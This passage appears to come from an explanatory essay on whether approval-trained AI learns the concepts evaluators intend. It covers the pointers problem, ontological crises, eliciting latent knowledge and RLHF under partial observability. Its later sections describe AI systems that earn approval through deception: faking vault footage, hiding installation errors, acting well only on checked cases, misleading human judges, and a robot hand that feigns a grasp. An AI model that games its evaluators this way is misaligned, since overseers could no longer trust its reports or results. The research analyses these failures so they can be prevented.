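$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[u(X)+g(Y)\mid do(a)\right]=\mathbb{E}_M\left[u(X)\mid do(a)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The extra term adds the same amount to every option, so she makes the same choices whether she cares about these strangers deeply or not at all.

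Solving the pointers problem requires matching the latent variables in the evaluator's model to things in the world or in another agent's model, and saying what makes a match correct. An AI that adopts her model will repeat her mistakes about the world. If the AI uses a more accurate model, that model may not contain the things she values.

Asking the evaluator to rate proposed actions instead of their results doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth points out that she would need an accurate model to foresee all the consequences, and that the action would have to fit into her model. A premodern farmer asked to approve a genetically engineered mango tree could not have fit the idea into their model of the world.

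### Ghosts, jade and phlogiston

Someone who wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy has a concept with no referent. If she rates a household robot on how happy it makes them, she will approve whenever something makes her think they are content, perhaps incense at the shrine and no creaking at night. The robot will learn to light incense and oil the stairs. However careful she is, her ratings can only train it to produce these impressions, because the ghosts don't exist. She would also give much the same ratings if she lit incense out of custom or because she liked the smell, but what she would want after she stopped believing in ghosts depends on which motive she has.

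This may do no harm, since a person can simply want ghosts to be happy if there are any. Demski imagined a harder case, in which someone explains her honesty, her diligence and even her not murdering her relatives by what her ancestors' ghosts would want. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she would lose her stated reasons for most of what she does, and she might not trust her own first reaction to the news. Few people's values depend so heavily on one belief, and most people who stop believing in ghosts go on protecting their families.

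A word can also turn out to cover two things. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, gave the example of jade, which can be either jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, or nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. He wrote that the two have the same texture and that the Chinese recognised no difference. A blog post, *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), disputes this history and refers readers to a book by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. By the post's account, the Chinese had long prized nephrite when a large shipment of jadeite arrived in the late eighteenth century. They could feel that it was a different material and called it "new jade", but came to use it in much the same way. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, observes that "jade" functioned as the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s. She concludes that philosophers need to distinguish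 scientific kinds from common ones.

Suppose a robot picked out jade for a carver in 1750 and had only ever handled nephrite. The carver's approval would be equally consistent with the robot having an internal state that stood for nephrite and one that stood for any stone that can be carved and polished like it. His ratings would not settle what to do with the first piece of jadeite, and he might not have known either. The buyers who accepted "new jade" were deciding what the word would cover, and a robot could learn their decision from ratings collected afterwards. A robot that applied the word to jadeite before that decision would not have misunderstood the carver, but it could still have spent his money on stone he didn't want.

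*Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) mentions phlogiston as a classification that scientists once respected and later discarded. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that a burning object released it, and that a candle under a jar went out when the air could absorb no more. Burning actually takes up oxygen. A chatbot trained on those chemists' approval would have learned to call charcoal rich in phlogiston, because charcoal burns away almost completely.

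The state behind that answer could still track something real, such as how completely a material burns, and the chatbot could give good advice about fuel. But it would go wrong where the theory does. Metals gain weight when they burn, although the theory says they lose a substance, and evaluators committed to phlogiston might have rewarded an ingenious excuse. So approval can connect a learner to a real property even when the evaluators' theory is false, but that property may not be the one the evaluators thought they were discussing.

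### Distinctions nobody has drawn

A concept can work well for years and still not settle a new kind of case. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, collects examples for testing mathematical theories of concepts. One commenter suggested adding "honesty" and gave the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. The commenter didn't think setting one was dishonest, because honesty applies to communication between agents and people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people the same way.

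Another reply compared an ambush in war with a false surrender. Both deceive the enemy, but waving a white flag to lure soldiers into a trap also damages a signal that both sides want to keep.

Evaluators who rate ordinary conversations will mark down a chatbot for telling users falsehoods. Their ratings fit both a rule against deceiving anyone and a narrower rule against deceiving those with whom one shares a practice of communicating. The evaluators haven't chosen between these rules, because the conversations they rated didn't involve cases like ants or ambushes. When such cases arise, the model will extend "honest" to them in one way or another, and the evaluators may then discover that they disagree among themselves.

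Values have a similar gap when it is unclear whom they cover. A person who wants people to be happy may never have asked herself whether a digital copy of a person would count. Zarncke (2026), in *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, calls this problem value referents and lists it separately because researchers often treat it as part of the pointers problem. His survey matched research programmes to open problems and found little work on this one, though he allows that differences in terminology or errors in his classification might explain why.

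### Fool's gold

Pyrite is a yellow mineral that people mistake for gold. A prospector who approves a lump of it as gold has made an error, but there may be nothing wrong with her concept. An externalist would say that her word "gold" refers to gold and she has applied it to the wrong thing.

Putnam argued for this with an imaginary metal that would have passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but would fail modern ones. Archimedes would have called it gold, but Putnam held that he would have been mistaken, because the Greek word for gold referred to the same metal as the English word does. On the rival view, "gold" means whatever passes the tests in use at the time, so Archimedes would have been right and the meaning has changed since.

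Putnam then imagined doing experiments while Archimedes watched. *X* might separate into two metals when melted, or vaporise at a different temperature from everything else Archimedes called gold. Archimedes could see this without knowing modern chemistry, and Putnam expected him to conclude that *X* might not be gold. If so, his use of the word "gold" already allowed for his tests being wrong.

The same procedure helps distinguish a faulty concept from a sound one that someone misapplies. If the prospector sees pyrite shatter under a hammer while gold flattens, she will stop approving pyrite, and her revised verdicts will pick out a real metal. A jade buyer who learns the chemistry may still accept both jadeite and nephrite. A person who becomes convinced that there are no ghosts cannot correct an earlier list of which ghosts are happy.

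Ordinary ratings record only the prospector's first verdicts. Suppose she approves 1,000 yellow nuggets by eye, of which 950 are gold and 50 are pyrite, and rejects every grey stone. Her approvals match a golden look better than they match gold, so training on them teaches the model her test for recognizing gold, as ratings by eye did with the mangoes.

She could instead test 100 randomly chosen yellow nuggets with a hammer, rate them by the result, and discard her ratings of the other yellow nuggets, nine-tenths of the total. About 95 of the 100 would be gold and 5 pyrite. A state for gold would now predict all 100 ratings and a state for golden looks only about 95, so the ratings would teach the right concept. This works because there is gold for the hammer to detect. No equivalent test would improve her ratings of contented ghosts, because there are no ghosts to detect.

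The externalist reply is less secure for words unlike "gold". Putnam noted that some diseases have no common hidden cause, only a cluster of symptoms, and that people's interests affect which properties count as important. For example, "water" can mean the pure chemical or the stuff in Lake Michigan. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that, because of this dependence on interests, Putnam's theory can't guarantee that a scientific word keeps its referent when beliefs change. We would then need a separate argument for each word to show that an earlier generation was talking about the same thing we are.

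### When the world-model changes

A similar problem can arise inside a single agent that learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined a machine whose designers told it to keep a region at a certain temperature and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, or don't appear at all, its goal no longer determines which states are good, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Approval training raises the same difficulty between two parties, because the person defines her goal in her own variables and the machine has to pursue it using different ones.

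De Blanc's proposal was to translate the goal. Let $U_0$ assign a value to each state *t* of the old ontology, and let $\phi(t \mid s)$ be the probability that state *s* of the new ontology corresponds to *t*. The value of the new state is then

$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

To find φ, he looked for two maps between the ontologies, one in each direction, that would let each ontology reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover what the agent's actions will do and what the agent will observe.

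He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched the new ends with the old ends, and split the middle one of the five places almost evenly between the two old middle places. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

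This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If it had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give a value of 1 to the second of the five places and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is much less obvious that an agent with that original goal should be half satisfied in the middle of the corridor.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, suited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. He also considered avoiding the crisis by having the agent maximise a reward signal, since the agent's possible inputs stay the same however its picture of the world changes. He found this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world. Approval has the same advantage, since a rating of 8 out of 10 stays well defined even if the evaluator's theory proves false, but it is also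 only a proxy for those changes.

### Demski's variations

Demski thought that people discussing the pointers problem were often talking about different things, and he separated them:

- People can't fully work out what their values imply, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better.
- An AI needs a way to aim at human values before it has a full description of them.
- Human behaviour fits too many sets of values. Stuart Armstrong showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, and can even favour values that are the reverse of the real ones.
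- The AI may not divide the world into the things that people value.
- The AI may change people so that their values become easier to satisfy.

He thought Wentworth's post was mainly about the mismatch between ontologies and the difficulty of working out one's own values. His example is depression. People speak of it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might accurately model each symptom and the links between them without a variable for depression. If people asked it to cure depression and rewarded it when they believed it had, it could learn to persuade them that it had succeeded. If it adopted their simpler model, it would treat them less effectively than it could.

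Wentworth suggested looking for the best translation between the two models, as de Blanc did. Demski objected that even the best translation may be bad, and that a good method should fail gracefully when it is. De Blanc's procedure, for example, selects the closest map it can find, so it might match "contented ghost" with "quiet house" and give no warning that the match is poor.

Demski preferred to start from a person who wants help with depression. This person doesn't need to understand the AI's model, but she needs grounds to believe that its estimates correlate with *Z*, her depression as she conceives of it. An AI that aimed to match her own estimate of *Z* instead would be trying to fool her. She may well trust the AI's estimate more than her own, as she might trust a psychiatrist whose theory of depression had won a Nobel prize and led to better treatments.

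This is a sensible account of trusting an expert, but it doesn't supply the missing referent. If depression is not a single condition, there is no independent value of *Z* to check the AI's estimates against. Demski accepts that people must then decide for themselves what would count as a more accurate model. Ratings could inform that decision if evaluators considered it explicitly, but a thumbs-up for a helpful conversation about low mood doesn't address it.

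### Trees, hens and butter

Most everyday concepts, unlike "ghost", refer to something real. As Wentworth argued about trees, any good predictor can find the patterns that help with prediction. *A Test Suite for Concepts* uses predictive value as its criterion for whether a concept "binds to" reality. The concept has to let its owner recognise new examples and predict their properties, which memorising old examples would not do.

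According to the post, however, researchers keep returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more to what people want from AI. One commenter doubted that even "chair" qualifies, because what unites stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats is that one person can sit on them. In the dialogue *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, researchers who defend natural abstractions claim that human concepts are natural, but concede that the hypothesis fails if those concepts are unnatural in important ways.

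Wentworth restated the point in 2025 with an example about hens. A farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This goal makes sense only if the hens have such an order, meaning that if one hen pecks a second and the second pecks a third, the first also pecks the third. Hens do behave this way, with rare exceptions that don't make the goal meaningless, and farmers understood this for centuries before researchers measured it. Wentworth also argued that higher-level patterns remain real when a more detailed theory describes the same system, just as a gas still has a temperature when we describe it molecule by molecule.

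This is a good answer to de Blanc's temperature example. The machine's definition in terms of atoms may fail, but a quantum model of the room still has to predict the thermometer reading, so the goal can still apply without its original definition. Phlogiston chemists also found patterns that later chemistry had to explain, such as which materials burn well.

If the hens have no pecking order, Wentworth sees two options for the farmer. He can try to create one, if having one is part of what he wants, or he can go back to whatever made him want the hen to be third. A person who learns that there are no ghosts could similarly ask why she wanted her ancestors to be happy, and might decide that she wants to honour their memory. She might give that reason in a conversation, but it isn't in her ratings of incense.

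A practical reply is that a current AI system, asked for the butter, takes the request to mean the butter on the table, although nobody has defined mathematically what "butter" refers to. Success of this sort has changed some researchers' minds about alignment in general. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news report, says that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The report itself says that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

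Ordinary requests are good evidence that models can acquire ordinary concepts, but they mostly test words like "butter", which people and models already use for the same real thing. If the evaluator and the model share a faulty concept, the evaluator won't complain. A chemist who asked the phlogiston chatbot why his candle went out would have received the answer he expected and rated it highly.

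## When a convincing result scores as highly as a true one

An evaluator who always recognises a ripe mango by taste can still approve sour ones if she doesn't taste them. Her concept of ripeness is good, but she sees only part of the evidence. Her approval may therefore reward a robot for tracking sugar, or just for filling a bin with fruit that looks ripe.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report written for the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem through an imaginary vault, where an AI operates the sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then carries out the actions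 whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

People can follow simple actions, but a long and intricate sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond whatever is in the room. The footage would look just as good and earn the same rating. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats them all. They also thought it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

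The predictor still has to account for the tampering, however. If a thief is going to cover the lens with a picture of the diamond, a predictor that ignored this would wrongly predict footage of an empty pedestal. The report uses the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses in this way but that doesn't show in the footage. To get at it, the developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

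Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it, and one of these is close to teleosemantics. Some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the thing in question, and the model should do better in training because of this correlation. In the vault example, training on prediction provides this kind of training history. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the predictor could therefore have a state that represents the diamond before anyone has rated any answers. People's ratings may or may not train the reporter to use that state.

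### Two reporters with the same answers

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. To define these reporters precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the person each have a world-model of the kind Wentworth described. The person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for every point in space that records what is there.

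A direct translator uses the predictor's own variables to report what the person should believe. It finds the points where there is a diamond and reports which of the person's options they fall under. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Evaluator's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
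|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief fakes the footage and takes the diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, both reporters get perfect scores. If they include the third row, the direct translator loses points for a true answer. Extra ratings could help a robot to distinguish sugar from colour because the evaluator could taste the mangoes whose colour didn't match their sugar. But here, the two reporters give different answers exactly when the evaluator is wrong.

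Someone with better evidence could label those cases instead. The report suggests, for example, having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and record what really happened. In the mango example, a colleague could dye some sour mangoes red and label them sour himself. A robot that predicted only what an ordinary onlooker would say about them would then lose points.

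But the training might produce a simulator of a more careful onlooker. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred will detect this without using the predictor's information about the diamond. It will do as well in training as the direct translator but miss an attack that depends on physics nobody understands. The report also considers AI assistants that would teach people more physics, but finds that training them might take far more computation than training the vault's AI.

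### Which reporter is easier to learn

When two reporters earn the same score, the result of training depends on which is easier to find. The human simulator seems more complicated than the direct translator, because it has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way to reason with it. The direct translator needs only a rule connecting each human concept to the predictor's variables. Developers who penalise complexity might therefore get the direct translator.

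The weakness of this argument is that the translator's rules may get longer as the predictor's variables become less like human ones, while the simulator's size depends only on how complicated the person's picture is. If the predictor worked entirely with atoms, the translator would need a long rule to count the people in a room. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, a capable predictor probably has a compact state for something like a diamond, or for sugar, and the rule could stay short. His hypothesis strengthens the simplicity argument for the direct translator in the case where Christiano and colleagues found it weakest, though they were looking for methods that would work even if the hypothesis were false.

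A second argument is that a penalty on computing time would favour the direct translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location in order to predict the footage, so the direct translator can look it up. The human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the footage. The translator's saving might grow as predictors became more powerful. But if the training questions are easy, simulating a person may take very little computation, and reading the right variables out of an enormous predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this problem than about the earlier ones, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might restore the translator's advantage.

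Another proposal relies on the predictor usually working out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final footage. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter that waits for the footage before answering. The report's counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Once he has rigged it, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it hasn't yet worked out whether he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could then say "safe" based on what people will believe.

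The report doesn't estimate how often these possible failures would occur. It rejected any training strategy that failed in even one plausible case, so it shows that ratings don't guarantee a direct translator, but not that training normally produces a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that some strategy works even in the worst case at about 50%.

There is some evidence that a model can represent the true answer internally while giving a false one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear formulas applied to a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer regardless of the model's output. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to make these errors, so the result doesn't show which reporter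 would be favoured by training on approval.

### What approval rewards when the evidence is partial

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly when a system earns more approval by looking good than by doing well, which the vault story leaves open. It uses a mathematical model of an evaluator who has only part of the evidence, and applies the model directly to the system's behaviour, without a separate reporter.

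Let *s* be everything that happens in one episode and *o* the part that the evaluator observes. The return function *G* gives the true value of each episode by her own standards. After observing *o*, she has a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), which says how probable she considers each episode that might have produced it. She rates the episode at the value she expects under that belief:

$$\hat{G}(o)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

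When she compares two episodes, the probability that she prefers one depends on the difference between these estimates, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if they depended on the true values. If every episode *s* always produces the same observation *O*(*s*), then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the score

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\hat{G}(O(s))$$

up to a constant. This is how good the episode looks to her. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Call this average $J_{\text{obs}}$, and call the average of the true values *J*.

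Lang and colleagues separate two ways in which she can be wrong about an episode:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\left(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\right),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\left(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\right)$$

A human evaluator can overestimate or underestimate how well a policy behaves. Deceptive inflation and overjustification are both defined relative to a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the evaluator's average overestimation and also looks better to her than the reference. It shows overjustification if it reduces her average underestimation but is really worse than the reference. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive.

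Overjustification makes the evaluator better informed, but it can take time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with her adviser. She could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, he learns more about it, but they don't discuss what she should do next.

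Their main theorem concerns a policy that looks best but isn't, compared with one that is truly best but doesn't look it. If observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Averaging the two errors over a policy's episodes gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar{E}^{+}-\bar{E}^{-}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is actually best, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is actually worse is overjustification.

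The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, which Coelho Mollo and Millière used in their example of judges who reward only truth. Removing the reward model doesn't help if the judges see only part of the evidence. But the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that both looks best and is best, and an evaluator may rate such a policy accurately.

### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues applied the theory to an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads a log of what it did. In one example, the assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If an installation fails and the message is discarded, the log looks as if the assistant never attempted the installation, which the evaluator minds less than a visible error. Unless the evaluator is suspicious enough of gaps in the log, the assistant earns more approval by hiding its failures.

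In a second example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, so silence could mean either success or a skipped installation. A distrustful evaluator assumes the assistant skipped it, so the assistant learns to print a long report that she would rather not read. A very trusting evaluator assumes success, and in one test the assistant learned to skip the installation. Both trust and suspicion can lead to bad results when the evaluator's beliefs don't match what the assistant actually does.

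These experiments used small simulated worlds and an artificial evaluator. In the first example, as the evaluator became more suspicious, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. The second example matched the predictions in all but four cases. The results confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they don't show how often real evaluators are misled.

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the episodes, understands how the world works and reasons perfectly about probabilities. In that case, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals *J*. Her estimates may be wrong about single episodes, but the errors cancel out on average. She could even rate a policy correctly without observing any episodes, by working out what it would achieve. Lang and colleagues regard this condition as unrealistic.

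### How many mangoes to taste

The fruit robot shows how much evidence may be enough. Suppose that when it chooses mangoes by sugar, 80% of those in the ripe bin look ripe and 90% are sweet. When it chooses by colour, 95% look ripe and only 60% are sweet. The evaluator tastes a randomly chosen share *q* of the fruit and approves the sweet ones. She judges the rest by eye. Her average approval is then

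$$\text{sugar: } 0.80(1-q)+0.90q=0.80+0.10q$$

$$\text{colour: } 0.95(1-q)+0.60q=0.95-0.35q$$

Choosing by sugar earns more approval than choosing by colour only if 0.45*q* is greater than 0.15, so she has to taste more than a third of the mangoes. If she tastes 30%, choosing by colour earns 84.5% approval and choosing by sugar earns 83%. If she tastes 40%, sugar earns 84% and colour earns 81%, although she still judges most of the fruit by eye. So approval based on partial evidence doesn't always favour appearances.

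If she tastes nothing and is sure that fruit which looks ripe is ripe, choosing by colour meets both of the definitions above. Suppose each ripe mango is worth 1. Choosing by colour is deceptive inflation because she overestimates at least 35% of the mangoes, compared with at most 10% when the robot chooses by sugar, and the bin looks better to her. It is also overjustification because she underestimates at most 5% of the mangoes, compared with at least 10% when the robot chooses by sugar, and the bin is actually worse. The robot gives up sweet fruit because she would reject any that was the wrong colour.

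The threshold depends on two differences. If choosing by colour improves the look of the fruit by *a*, and choosing by sugar improves its sweetness by *b*, then sugar wins when

$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.30. If colour improved the fruit's appearance by only 0.05, she would need to taste just over a seventh of the mangoes. If the two methods differed in sweetness by only 0.05, with *a* still at 0.15, she would need to taste more than three-quarters. Approval therefore rules out a substitute more easily when it produces much worse fruit than when its fruit is nearly as good.

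All this assumes that the robot can't tell which fruit she will taste. Suppose she always tastes the mangoes at the front of the bin. The robot could choose those by sugar and the others by colour, which would earn

$$0.90q+0.95(1-q)=0.95-0.05q$$

This beats both other methods whenever she tastes some but not all of the fruit. If she tastes half, the results are as follows.

| How the robot chooses | Approval | Sweet fruit |
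|---|---|---|
| Always by sugar | 85% | 90% |
| Always by colour | 77.5% | 60% |
| By sugar if she will taste it, otherwise by colour | 92.5% | 75% |

Even if she tastes more mangoes, always choosing by sugar won't become the method she approves of most unless she tastes them all. She can remove the robot's advantage by waiting until it has finished sorting and then picking mangoes to taste at random. This is harder with a chatbot, because a question often reveals whether anyone can check the answer. A model could learn to give accurate answers to questions that evaluators can check and convincing answers to the rest.

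Such a robot has states that track sugar and colour, and training on approval has led it to use both. A researcher who examined only the fruit that the evaluator tastes would conclude that training had connected "ripe" to sugar, and would be right about that fruit.

### What the ratings leave undetermined

If the trouble comes from treating an evaluator's impressions as facts, developers could try to allow for her limited view. Suppose they know exactly what she believes after every observation. Lang and colleagues ask which return functions would still produce the same ratings. Their answer is that a different function $\tilde{G}$ fits her choices equally well if and only if

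$$\tilde{G}=G+G'+c,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\ \text{ for every observation } o$$

Here *c* is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. *G*′ is a change in the values that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes, and that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity.

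Suppose the evaluator never tastes the fruit and believes a red mango has an 80% chance of being sweet. If she values a sweet one at 1 and a sour one at 0, she will rate red mangoes at 0.8. She would give the same rating if she valued every red mango at 0.8, sweet or not, or if she valued sweet ones at 0 and sour ones at 4, since 0.2 × 4 is 0.8. Even someone who knew her beliefs perfectly could not tell from these ratings whether she wanted sweetness, redness or sourness.

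The assistant that discards error messages has the same problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched the messages off, so developers can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the ratings. The ratings are compatible with a return function that assigns an enormous value to success with the messages off. A system that learned this function would keep hiding errors even if its developers had correctly described what the evaluator could see.

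Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. The method found it in three. It failed in one of the cases with hidden errors because of the ambiguity. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes as well, and they attributed that success to luck. They proved that where there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs leads to only a small mistake about her values.

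### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

People are likely to think about a few features of a crate of mangoes, such as whether the fruit is sweet or red. They don't assign probabilities to every possible history of the crate. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this idea and proposes interpreting an evaluator's feedback according to what she believed had happened, even if she was wrong. If she approved a dyed mango because she thought it was sweet, her approval is evidence that she values sweetness.

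In their model, each outcome *s* really has each feature *f* to some degree $\lambda_f(s)$. After observing *o*, the evaluator believes that the feature is present to the degree $\varepsilon_f(o)$. She gives each feature a weight $w_f$, so that

$$\text{her rating}=\sum_f \varepsilon_f(o)\,w_f,\qquad \text{true value}=\sum_f \lambda_f(s)\,w_f$$

The developers find the weights from her ratings, using her beliefs, and then apply the same weights to the real features. Suppose she thinks that red mangoes have an 80% chance of being sweet and green ones a 30% chance, and rates them at 0.8 and 0.3. She may care about sweetness, redness or both. The ratings give two equations:

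$$0.8\,w_{\text{sweet}}+w_{\text{red}}=0.8,\qquad 0.3\,w_{\text{sweet}}=0.3$$

The only solution gives sweetness a weight of 1 and redness a weight of 0. A sour mango dyed red therefore gets a corrected score of 0, although she would have rated it 0.8. The developers can infer from her ratings that she wants sweet fruit, even though she has never tasted anything. This works because she was not fully certain that red mangoes were sweet, and the developers knew how certain she was.

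Comparisons provide less information than ratings. If the evaluator only says how much better red mangoes are than green ones, the developers learn that the difference is 0.5. That would also fit an evaluator who doesn't care about sweetness and gives redness a weight of 0.5. A comparison between two red mangoes that she has tasted, one sweet and one sour, would show which kind of evaluator she is. Lang and Forré therefore develop their main theory for ratings and warn that some of its guarantees may fail for comparisons.

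The method requires the developers to know a great deal: which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly she believes each one is present after each observation, and how strongly each is really present in any outcome they want to score. They must also assume that her values add up feature by feature. The only thing they don't have to know in advance is how much she cares about each feature. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" would always meet these demands, but that the developers would already have to know the answer to say how much goodness each outcome contained.

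Even with all this information, the method fails if the evaluator never notices a certain kind of flaw. In one example, she rates pieces of code and misses a security weakness in one of them. Her ratings are consistent with her giving security weaknesses any weight, including a positive one, so a system might infer that she likes them. But if she recognises a weakness in another piece of code, the developers can work out how much she dislikes it and mark down the first piece as well, although she approved of it.

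The evaluator can misjudge some cases, as long as the real features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted combination of the features she believes she sees in the cases she rates. This requires that, for each kind of problem, she sometimes believes it is present. If she never believes she sees a particular feature, knowing something about her values beforehand can make up for it. Lang and Forré give the example of inferring a child's taste in stories when none of the stories she rates is scary. If children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, how much she likes scary stories can be inferred from her reaction to moral lessons.

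Mistakes about her beliefs lead to mistakes about her values. Suppose the developers think she gives red mangoes an 80% chance of being sweet, but she gives them 60% and therefore rates them at 0.6. The equations then give redness a weight of −0.2, and they conclude that she slightly dislikes red fruit. A robot that acted on this would prefer a green mango to an equally sweet red one.

Nobody can list every feature that matters to a person, so Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal states of a very capable AI model. The model would supply the real features when shown complete outcomes, and the evaluator's beliefs when shown only what she saw. This should work best when the evaluator is missing information, as when she has a photograph of a mango but can't measure its sugar. The developers would fit the weights while showing the model the same photographs, and afterwards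 give it the sugar measurements too. If the weights had become attached to the model's internal state for sweetness, its score for a dyed mango would fall once it had the measurement.

If the evaluator has all the evidence but doesn't understand it, the model would also have to reproduce her blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its internal states still represent the truth, and those states would then misrepresent what the evaluator believed.

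As in Wentworth's hopeful case, training on approval would only select among states the model already has. Those states would have to indicate how sweet any mango is, including mangoes the evaluator would misjudge.

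## What experiments with approval-trained models have found

Several teams have trained models on approval, or on an imitation of it, and then checked whether the approved answers were true. A few have also searched inside models for information that the answers left out. Their results depend heavily on what the evaluators could check.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

In an early case from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference because a single camera shows little depth. The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

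DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* reports that the same method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips. A short clip shows nearly everything that makes a movement a backflip, so a movement that looks like a backflip almost always is one. The robot hand is only an anecdote about one task, and it gives no evidence about whether any state inside the robot registered contact with the object.

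### Convincing answers about a story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect when people judge text. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. For the passage task, 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

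For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
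| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

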